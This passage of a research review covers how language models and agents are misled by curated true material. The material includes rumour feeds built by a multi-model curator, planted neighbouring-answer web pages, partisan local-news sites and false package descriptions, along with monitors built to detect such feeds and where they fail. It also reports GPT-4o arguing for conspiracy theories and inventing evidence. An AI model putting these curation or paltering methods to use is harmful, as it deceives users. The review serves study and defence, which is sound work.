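Ahmed Merabet was a police officer who died in the 2015 attack on the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo. The attackers had already killed journalists inside the building when he died, but according to one rumour he was the first victim. The curator's posts described Merabet's patrol near the building, called him the first to confront the attackers and later reported his death. No post gave the order of the deaths. A model that read the posts concluded that he had died first and put its confidence at 92%. All five runs of the model accepted the rumour.

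Hu and colleagues state the condition in two parts:

$$\text{LT}(p_i)=1\ \text{ for every post } p_i,\qquad E\not\models h^*$$

LT stands for "local truth", meaning that a post agrees with the record of the event. $E$ is the evidence from which the curator built the posts, and $h^*$ is the target claim. The second part means that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, even when the reader puts all of it together. The curator succeeds if the reader accepts the claim anyway.

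It can be reasonable to accept a claim that the evidence doesn't establish. Five positive studies are a reason to think a drug works, even if they don't establish that it does. The January paper describes its target claims as fabricated, but they include rumours that the original dataset labels only "unverified", and some of those may be true. One target was the claim that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam. The posts mentioned reports that he had converted, so a model that accepted the claim was mostly trusting those reports.

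### Selecting, writing and ordering the posts

The material came from real Twitter conversations about six events, including the 2014 siege of a Sydney café and the Germanwings crash. Tweets from threads labelled as true or as non-rumours formed a pool of 4,950 pieces of evidence, and 1,090 rumours were the targets.

Hu and colleagues call their procedure Generative Montage, after the film technique. In a well-known demonstration of montage, viewers saw different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the shots around it. Three copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, act as the curator. A Writer picks material from the pool and drafts an account that makes the rumour plausible without stating it as fact. An Editor divides the draft into short posts and orders them. A Director checks the posts against the source tweets, scores how strongly the posts suggest the rumour, and returns them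 for revision. The finished posts, about seven per rumour for Charlie Hebdo, appear in a simulated feed under several invented accounts.

This curator does more than choose documents, because the posts are newly written and their wording can hint at things the original tweets didn't. The Director checked whether the posts were true, but it was also tasked with making them misleading. That is a weaker safeguard than in Yang and colleagues' study of one-sided articles, where people checked against the sources.

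Before seeing the rumour, each reader summarised the feed and gave its confidence in its own conclusion. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. Hu and colleagues repeated this five times for each rumour.

### How often the models accepted the rumours

The eight proprietary models accepted the rumours 74.4% of the time on average, and the six open ones 70.3%. These are seven of the 14:

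| Model | All events | Highest rate for one event | Lowest rate for one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 98.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.5% | 94.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 88.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 76.8% | 88.5% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% | 64.4% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4% | 63.6% | 16.7% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best. The newest Claude model in the test accepted less than half as many rumours as the oldest, and GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than its smaller versions did. The January paper concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but its evidence comes mainly from small open models. For example, telling two of them to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3 and 7 percentage points in the November figures.

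The percentages also suggest that the sample was smaller than 1,090. For the event about Vladimir Putin's absence from public view, the paper lists 126 rumours, but ten of the 14 models have rates that are whole multiples of 1/30. Six rumours with five runs each would produce that pattern. The same reasoning gives 35, 33, 40, 33 and 11 rumours for the other events, for a total of 158 across all six. Hu and colleagues also had 158 rumours left after removing duplicates for a later test. The averages may therefore rest on 158 distinct claims, which is still enough to show a large effect.

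The models didn't already believe the rumours. In a later test with three small models, acceptance was 57%, 60% and 89% after the models read the feeds, but only 6%, 6% and 20% when they answered from memory. The main experiment has no matching figure for an ordinary feed about the same event, so we can't tell how much of the acceptance the arrangement caused.

Hu and colleagues did compare different versions of the procedure on the Charlie Hebdo rumours:

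| Procedure | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 77.0% |
| Without the Editor's ordering | 69.7% |
| Without the Director's revisions | 63.5% |
| One model with a single prompt | 26.8% |

Ordering the posts added about seven points. Most of the advantage over a single prompt seems to come from dividing up the work and revising it, though the versions also differ in their prompts and number of model calls. No version showed readers the unedited tweets, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

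Longer feeds weren't always more effective. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, acceptance was highest at 11 to 15 posts and lower at 16 to 20. The January paper suggests that additional posts make contradictions more likely, but the longer feeds also had different content.

### Five votes and a judge

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a second stage of review would catch the errors. When they took a majority vote of the five runs, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the model family. If each run had accepted 74% of rumours independently of the others, a majority would have accepted 89% of them. The lower figures suggest that the runs, which had all read the same feed, tended to get the same rumours right and the same ones wrong. A majority vote corrects an error only when most of the runs avoid it.

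A separate judge model then read the feed and all five reports, and accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8% of rumours when it was the reader, so this was a weak test of oversight. A stronger judge, or one that could look up other sources, might do better.

### Newer models and unedited pictures

Some of these gaps are smaller in *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment from the same group that used still images from videos. It began with 61 videos and 544 claims that the videos contradict. The curator chose 5 to 12 authentic frames and could add captions describing what was visible. For example, pictures of residents waiting and a rescue boat leaving can suggest that rescuers abandoned the residents, if the curator leaves out the evacuation in between.

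On average, six recent proprietary models accepted 61.9% of the false claims. GPT-6 Sol accepted 62.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 63.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 48.6%. When the models instead saw frames sampled from the whole video, they accepted only about 8%, whether the frames were in chronological order or shuffled. The main text experiment lacks this comparison, which shows that the curator's choice and arrangement of material caused most of the acceptances.

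Captions weren't necessary either. In a test on 38 claims about aerospace operations, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 72.1% after seeing the pictures alone and 63.7% after seeing them with their captions. Hu and colleagues suggest that an accurate caption limits what a reader can imagine about a picture. The version without captions comes closest to pure selection, because the curator only picked and ordered the pictures.

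Results with pictures may not carry over to text, since a model might understand a written account better than a series of stills. But they make it harder to dismiss the earlier findings as a weakness of old models.

### Influence and support

One way to detect a misleading feed would be to look for the post that most influences the reader. Hu and colleagues tried this with six small open models and 223 feeds that had already misled another model. They measured how much each post, shown alone, raised a model's belief in the rumour. They then removed the most influential post from the feed and asked the model again.

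Removing the most influential post changed the models' verdict on the rumour from true to false in 15.5% of feeds, while removing another post at random did so in 4.8%. The models had initially accepted the rumour in about 60% of the feeds, so this removal reversed roughly a quarter of the acceptances. Most acceptances remained, which suggests that the story seldom depends on a single post. Adding the influential posts to ordinary feeds didn't consistently raise belief in the rumour, so their effect depended on the posts around them.

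This method can identify which posts influence the reader, but not which ones mislead. For example, a true report giving the exact order of deaths in an attack would probably be the most influential post in the feed, and removing it would rightly lower the reader's belief too.

To test this problem directly, Hu and colleagues built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and could check whether a set of posts established a claim. They looked at how much the influence of individual posts varied within each feed. Then they set an alarm threshold that only a tenth of feeds made of short, randomly chosen facts would exceed. These are the shares of longer, story-like feeds that exceeded it:

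| Reader | Misleading story | Story from randomly chosen facts, claim unsupported | Story that establishes its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 71% | 81% |

The alarm would go off for sound stories at least as often as for misleading ones, because it reacts to storytelling and good evidence can also come as a story.

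### A monitor that looks for direct support

Hu and colleagues therefore built Grounded Monitor, which checks what each post says about the claim instead of how the reader reacts. A classifier, again GPT-4.1-mini, gives every post one of four labels. The post may establish the claim on its own, merely suggest it, count against it, or be irrelevant. The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim, which Hu and colleagues call salience:

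$$\text{salience}=\frac{n_g+n_a-n_u}{\lceil n/2\rceil}$$

Here $n$ is the number of posts, $n_g$ the number that establish the claim, $n_a$ the number that suggest it and $n_u$ the number that count against it. The denominator is half of $n$, rounded up, and the monitor limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim.

Suppose a feed has seven posts, and four suggest that an airport has closed, one suggests that it is open, and two are irrelevant. Salience is $(4-1)/4=0.75$, so the alarm goes off. Replacing one of the irrelevant posts with an accurate official notice of the closure would keep the alarm silent.

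The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of the ordinary ones. But the ordinary feeds were random samples of posts about the same event, in chronological order, and few of those posts concerned the rumour. Telling the two apart mostly requires noticing that many posts in one feed concern the same claim.

A harder test is to compare the misleading feeds with feeds that the same procedure built around true claims:

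| | Rumours | True claims | Ordinary feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of feeds | 158 | 80 | 158 |
| Average salience | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Feeds with a post that establishes the claim | 6.3% | 38.8% | – |
| Feeds flagged | 91.1% | – | 4.4% |

Salience is almost the same for rumours and true claims, so only the check for direct support can separate them. The monitor found such support for 31 of the 80 true claims. The other 49 would set off the alarm if their salience reached 0.5, and most probably did, since salience averaged 0.89. The monitor is therefore likely to raise many false alarms when used to screen well-argued feeds.

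The 6.3% figure for rumours is also odd. If a post is true and establishes a claim, the claim must be true. So in those ten feeds, either the classifier made a mistake, the post was inaccurate, or the rumour was true.

One reason for the false alarms is that the monitor can't combine posts. Two altitude readings taken a minute apart can show that a plane was descending rapidly, though neither does so alone. The monitor would label both as mere suggestions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a version that would check each step of an argument, but they haven't built it. Ordinary reasoning from documents often requires combining them. For example, a reader needs all ten drug studies to reach the 34% figure.

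### What the extra answer contributes

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the monitor helps readers. When the alarm went off, four small models received a warning that no post directly supported the claim. Their accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In feeds rebuilt with fictional names, so that the models couldn't rely on what they remembered, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

However, only the models with the monitor could answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". "Uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour and as wrong for a true claim. Because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each scored lower on the originals.

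The warning also told models to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggested the claim. The improvement could therefore come from better judgment, from the extra option or from a general reluctance to say "true". Offering the third answer without the warning would help separate these explanations. Reporting accuracy separately for true claims would show how much the extra caution lowers it.

Detection was also hard with pictures. When Claude Haiku 5.5 inspected whole sequences of sports images, it caught 21.4% of the misleading ones and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the others. When it looked at one picture at a time, it did about as well as chance.

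### A persuader that has to tell the truth

The Liverpool results suggest that a curator loses little by sticking to true statements, but an experiment with people suggests the opposite. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

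The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. Costello and colleagues treat the study that tested this instruction as exploratory because they didn't preregister it separately.

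Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as the curator wanted. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. On these figures, weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't comply account for the rest.

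A truthful case could still mislead people. Under the accuracy instruction, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or place two true claims side by side, much as the Liverpool curator did.

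### Why the results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Costello and colleagues compared a truthful persuader with one that could lie. The Liverpool experiments had no lying curator, so their 74% acceptance rate may be lower than lies would have achieved. Another experiment suggests that a curator limited to true statements misleads a model less often than one who can lie. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that true statements about a different place, time or thing pulled six models away from a correct answer 29.3% of the time, while matched false statements did so 75.4% of the time.

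The studies also differ in the falsehoods they target. Many of the Liverpool rumours are close to the truth. In the Sydney siege, the feed reported a count of 13 people, and the reader only had to assume that all of them were hostages. Most conspiracy theories in the other study were much further from the truth, and a model that lists accurate facts about the moon landing will soon include some that count against a hoax. A curator limited to true documents should therefore be most successful at promoting small errors about dates, numbers, causes or motives, because the available facts may be compatible with such an error and few people will have published a rebuttal.

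Preparation probably matters too. GPT-4o argued from memory in a live conversation, with one set of instructions. The Liverpool curator had a pool of evidence and several rounds of revision, and acceptance fell to 26.8% when a single prompt replaced that process. With more preparation, a truthful persuader might have changed people's views more.

The readers were also in different positions. People in the conspiracy study brought their own knowledge and could question the model. The Liverpool readers had to judge whether a feed supported a claim, without other sources or the option to answer "uncertain". A rate of acceptance can't be converted into points on a belief scale either, so the figures don't show whether people or models are easier to mislead. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same claims and the same true and false material.

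The accuracy instruction worked partly because the persuading model stopped complying. In a fourth study, GPT-5.2 had no such instruction and was allowed to invent evidence, but it still argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. A model's resistance offers no protection against a curator who uses a more compliant model or picks the documents by hand.

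## True pages that answer a slightly different question

The Liverpool curator had to combine several posts into a story, but a single true statement can be enough to mislead an agent if it answers a question very close to the one the user asked. In the Best Picture example, "Which film did they announce first?" and "Which film officially won?" are so similar that a search about one easily finds pages about the other. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues at Duke University measured how often agents mix up such questions. The name refers to an agent that has a source for its answer but hasn't checked that the source fits the question.

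### Changing one detail

Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 change one detail in each so that the answer also changed. One original question asks how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024 (123), and its rewrite asks about 2023 (108). Another asks who fits a list of biographical clues, and its rewrite asks who that person's brother is. A separate check removed rewrites that were ambiguous or still had the original answer.

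For each question, the researchers then made ten web pages that answered the rewritten version, and asked agents the original question. On three of the benchmarks, the search tool mixed these pages with ordinary Google results, ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query and returned the top ten. On the fourth, BrowseComp+, the researchers added the pages to a fixed collection of documents.

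Some of the added pages may not have been true. Three people checked 40 of the rewritten questions and answers. They agreed that all 40 answers were wrong for the original question, as intended, but they verified only 34 as correct for the rewritten one.

### What the agents answered

Each agent tried every question three times with the added pages and three times without:

| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy without added pages | Accuracy with them | Gave the neighbouring answer |
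|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | XBench | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| | GAIA | 66.0% | 57.3% | 17.7% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 27.0% | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| | HLE | 28.7% | 26.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | XBench | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| | GAIA | 59.0% | 53.3% | 22.0% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 31.7% | 22.0% | 29.0% |
| | HLE | 30.7% | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | XBench | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |
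| | GAIA | 62.3% | 57.0% | 10.7% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 43.0% | 52.3% | 5.0% |
| | HLE | 46.7% | 44.7% | 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on XBench. Six of the eleven falls were statistically significant at the 95% level. The average fall varied widely between agents, from 8.9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch and 8.5 for GPT-5 mini to 0.3 for Gemini 3 Flash.

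Every agent gave the neighbouring answer in some runs on every benchmark. The rate at which they gave it is usually higher than the loss of accuracy, because agents also gave it on questions they would have got wrong anyway. On BrowseComp+, for example, Tongyi DeepResearch gave it in 36.3% of runs, but its accuracy fell by only 7.7 points. A curator who wants a particular answer would count all of those runs as successes.

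The adoption rate is

$$\Pr[M(q;\,C\cup D)=b]$$

where $M$ is the agent, $q$ the original question, $C$ the ordinary search results, $D$ the added pages and $b$ the neighbouring answer. The formula doesn't subtract the cases in which the agent would have answered $b$ without the added pages, perhaps by misreading a date. It therefore somewhat overstates how many of these answers the pages caused.

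Counting how often a model gives the answer to the neighbouring question misses some of the effects of these pages. One question asked for a chemical's catalogue number, and the added pages gave a molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi DeepResearch correctly identified this as a weight, but then searched for a compound that weighed 325.8 and returned that compound's catalogue number. This error wouldn't be counted, because the model didn't give the molecular weight as its answer.

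True pages about a related question can also help. Adding such pages raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on BrowseComp+ by 9.3 points. One question in the benchmark described a short-lived games company and asked for the protagonist of a game that the company had adapted for a console. Without the added pages, Gemini named the wrong character. With them, it identified the game as *Venture*, looked up the protagonist and correctly answered "Winky".

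### Opening the page

Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict how well an agent will resist the added pages. Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally accurate on XBench without them. Zhang and colleagues then looked at one run per question with the pages added, and the pages appeared in the search results in all 100 runs for each agent. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in only 2.

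The researchers don't know why. They suggest that the agents may differ in how they use tools, keep track of context or were trained. Gemini still gave the neighbouring answer in 7.7% of its XBench runs. It probably took some of those answers from the search result previews, which also contained that answer.

In the traces that Zhang and colleagues compared, Gemini more often kept to the exact condition in the question. Tongyi, for instance, correctly identified the person who fitted the biographical clues but then gave the name of that person's brother. Tongyi did better than GPT-5 mini, though, on a question about how many albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009. It noticed that an added page covered 2001 to 2009, checked the list of albums and gave the right number, while GPT-5 mini copied the page's answer.

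### Repeating one answer

In the main experiment, all ten pages for a question gave the same answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested Tongyi DeepResearch on 100 questions with pages that answered several different rewrites of each question. With several different answers instead of one repeated answer, adoption fell from 20.2% to 15.0%, and the agent's accuracy rose much more, from 49.5% to 73.0%.

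The breakdown of the adoption figures implies that the agent got 72 of these 100 questions right without any added pages. Ten pages with the same neighbouring answer therefore lowered its score by more than 22 points, while ten pages with a mixture of answers did not lower it. Perhaps the agent could tell from the mixture that there were several similar questions to distinguish. The models in GroupQA were also more easily swayed by rewordings of one document than by different documents.

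Timing and format seemed to matter less. Adoption was 9% when the added evidence appeared early in the agent's search, 10% in the middle and 15% late. With 100 runs for each timing, the difference could be due to chance. Adoption was 23% when pages gave the answer in a labelled field and 19% when they gave it in ordinary prose.

### When the right evidence is there too

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran in Farsi and English. People checked every statement in it against Wikipedia. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint given with the question truthfully describes his second marriage, to a German student.

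Unlike the Duke experiment, this test has a baseline. On the English questions, nine models chose the answer suggested by the hint 22.7% of the time before seeing the hint and 67.1% of the time afterwards. Their average accuracy fell from 48% to 23%.

Shafiei and colleagues also showed models the hint together with a statement of the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o then got 98.5% of the English questions right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 57.3%. This suggests that a true but irrelevant statement misled the stronger models mainly when the relevant one was missing. To mislead them, a curator would have to push the right page out of the top results as well as get the neighbouring page in.

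These models date from 2025 or earlier. They had to reply with just the number of an option, which gave them little chance to reason. The correct answer was also stated more explicitly than it would be on many real pages.

### Posts that nobody planted

Zhang and colleagues never put their pages on the public web, because pages written around benchmark questions could spoil those benchmarks for future tests. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real search engine would index such pages or rank them above established sites. The researchers also tailored the pages to questions they already knew, whereas a real curator would have to guess what users will ask.

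Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used material that people had posted for their own reasons. Their dataset, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit. Eight models judged whether the claims were true, either from memory or with documents retrieved from this collection. All eight did worse with the documents. These are the results for five of them:

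| Model | From memory | With one document | With five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the documents had no bearing on the claim they were collected for, and the collection didn't include PolitiFact's own articles. A model that already knows something about American politics may well do better without these documents, so the result doesn't mean that retrieval is generally harmful.

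The result also can't be attributed to true documents, because Zeng and colleagues didn't check whether the documents were accurate. They called a document "misleading" if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict when it was the only context. When models received only misleading documents, their accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, partly because the researchers had selected documents that misled a similar model.

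Some of the misleading documents were wrong, such as one that falsely compared California's job growth with the national average. Others were opinions, or questions such as whether it was normal to pay so much tax. At least one was accurate but covered the wrong period. It reported low job creation in 2024, and a system used it to reject a true claim about job growth in the 2000s. This is the same mistake as giving the 2023 figure for new staff when asked about 2024. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many errors were of this kind.

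Corrective RAG, a method designed to cope with bad retrieval, didn't help. It scores documents for relevance and searches the web when the scores aren't high enough. Llama 2 got 50.6% of the claims right from memory but 37.2% with this method, partly because the web searches brought in more unhelpful material.

### Checking a page against the question

Unlike disputed questions about carbon rules, the Duke questions have right answers. Users don't know them, but an agent can often spot the mistake by comparing the question with the page, such as when the question is about 2024 and the page is about 2023. But with the ten drug studies, the reader needs to know about studies that aren't in the file. Lazy grounding should therefore be easier to prevent than most kinds of selective disclosure.

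This depends on the page stating what its answer applies to. The pages in the experiment did, because Zhang and colleagues discarded any that left out the changed detail. A real page might give the number of new staff without a year, and the agent would have to find the date elsewhere.

As a simple defence, Zhang and colleagues told a GPT-5 mini agent on XBench to keep the question's conditions in mind and to establish exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. Adoption of the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, and accuracy without them stayed about the same. The instruction seems to have helped the agent reject the neighbouring answer more than find the right one.

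A stricter defence could remove every page that doesn't match the question, but that would also remove useful clues such as the name of the game *Venture*. It would be better to let the agent read such pages and check the match when it settles on an answer.

Later work from the same Duke group suggests what to look for in that check. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 1,350 search logs from five agents into diagrams of which results led to which later searches and to the final answer, then tested whether the diagrams could be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

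One measure on the BrowseComp benchmark counted how many of the question's conditions appeared anywhere in the agent's searches. Given one right and one wrong run by the same agent, it ranked the right one higher only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. An agent that searches for "2024" may still base its answer on a page about 2023. Counting only the conditions on the main chain of evidence leading to the answer raised the figure to 76%.

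However, an agent can also search methodically for the wrong thing. In one run, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the musician Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It kept collecting information about them even after finding facts that contradicted the question, and the run still scored well. Sang and colleagues didn't add misleading pages, so their method hasn't been tested against a curator. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Lazy Grounding* experiment or published a defence specifically for it.

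Zhang and colleagues also worry that sellers could publish accurate product pages that closely match a shopper's request but fail one of its conditions. *CAVEAT* (2026) found a different weakness when it tested shopping agents in stores designed to steer them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times in the hardest tasks. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met all the shopper's requirements but wasn't the best one available, so checking the product against the request would not have prevented the purchase.

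## Election chatbots and partisan local news sites in 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the misleading material themselves. During the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked how often chatbots cited pages that political groups had published for their own purposes. These pages were on "pink slime" sites, NewsGuard's term for partisan websites that pose as independent local news.

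### What the chatbots cited

Two NewsGuard analysts published the audit in Politico's magazine in September. As they explain in the extracts in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), they chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and based their questions on candidates and issues that those sites had recently covered. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, or 24 each if the analysts asked all of them the same number of questions. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

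| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

Only one answer mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. In 13 answers, the text cited only partisan sites, although the list of sources at the end included others.

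One answer changes a chatbot's score by about four percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The overall figure also doesn't measure how often voters come across these sites, because the analysts asked only about things the sites had covered. In the laboratory tests of added articles, the questions were likewise limited to things the articles covered.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. The analysts suggest the gap may come more from how often the left-leaning sites post than from political bias in the chatbots. If so, a side can gain an advantage by publishing more.

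In a separate test, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. ChatGPT cited sites in this group in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

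The statement about McCann's plan may well be true. If one site publishes articles only about one candidate's policies and nobody does the same for the opponents, that candidate could easily end up with the most detailed *published* plan. But a voter who wanted to know which candidate cares about affordability mainly learned that one of them had more material online.

### Who runs the sites

Groups on both sides run or fund such sites. The networks that NewsGuard tracks include Metric Media, Courier Newsroom and The American Independent. Courier, founded by the Democratic operative Tara McGowan, planned to have 20 outlets before the midterms, according to the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Dem 'Fake News' Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms*. In Alaska's Senate race, a local newspaper traced The Alaska Independent to American Independent Media and The Alaska Navigator to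 One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). These are examples, not a list of the twelve sites in the audit.

The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes several conservative-leaning sites, including The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, that disclosed their owner, Lincoln Media, deep in their privacy policies, where few people look. A chatbot that retrieves passages about a candidate is unlikely to retrieve a privacy policy. NPR's reporters couldn't find out who was responsible for another site, the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement, as did one of the candidates the sites promote.

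### What the audit doesn't establish

The analysts counted citations, which doesn't measure whether the cited articles were accurate or how the chatbots would have answered without these sites. The latter is hard to test because nobody can easily remove a network of sites from the web and ask again. In some of the 81 answers, the partisan site may have supplied only a minor detail that other sources also contained.

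The audit doesn't show that the sites' owners were trying to reach chatbots either. *Just in time for the midterms* (Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2022) described a network of five such sites that launched in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and bought Facebook advertisements to find readers. The Kalamazoo Beacon's code includes text, visible to software but not to ordinary visitors, that labels its stories as news articles and describes the site as reporting on southwest Michigan, but publishers have long written such descriptions for search engines.

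We also don't know whether any voter changed their mind, since the audit didn't involve any chatbot users. Novaknown cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 13% of US adults said they used chatbots to get news.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also decided which sites counted as pink slime. NPR's test makes the result more credible, because NPR relied on a different firm, VisionHeight, to identify the network and still found that ChatGPT cited it about half the time. But NPR's test supports the figure only for ChatGPT, since Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network's sites.

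### Rejecting a lie and noticing a slant

A month before the audit, chatbots had looked much better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran using 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots, including Copilot, all of which were also in the later audit.

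On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots failed to challenge a false story less often than search engines did. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the story uncritically. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a similar result for ten Western chatbots, which failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time.

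The two tests scored different things, so the 75% figure for lies and the 1% figure for slant are not comparable success rates. An answer can cite a slanted site and still be fair. Differences between the tasks do help explain the results, though. A question about a bombed monastery contains a claim to check, and a chatbot that searches for it can find a report that contradicts it. The question about affordability contains no suspicious claim, and if every sentence in the Beacon's stories about McCann is accurate, there is nothing to debunk. The chatbot would have to consider why the site writes about only one candidate.

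Chatbots can sometimes flag a doubtful source. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. But a chatbot may be less likely to flag a site that has published 16 stories, because such a site is far less well known than Chinese state media.

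Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Many American local newspapers have closed, and pink slime sites have taken their place. A chatbot may therefore find dozens of reports about the monastery but very few about a House candidate's housing policy.

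### Telling the model who is speaking

One possible remedy is to tell the chatbot who is behind each page. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a version of this in *Standing, Not Truth*, using agents that choose software packages, the ready-made components programmers add to their projects. The agent sees entries for two competing packages. Each entry has facts recorded by the registry, such as the last release date, and a description written by the package's publisher.

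In the test, one publisher adds a false sentence about a rival's package, typically that it is no longer maintained. In one example, the honest publisher's package had a release fourteen months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent installed the other package because its publisher had described it as the "maintained successor".

Louck and colleagues built 24 pairs of packages and gave each pair three versions, in which the recorded facts favoured the honest package by different margins. Without the false sentence, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always chose the honest package. With it, the model chose the dishonest one in all 72 cases. The researchers then tried several remedies, and also measured how often each one changed the model's choice between real packages with no planted claim:

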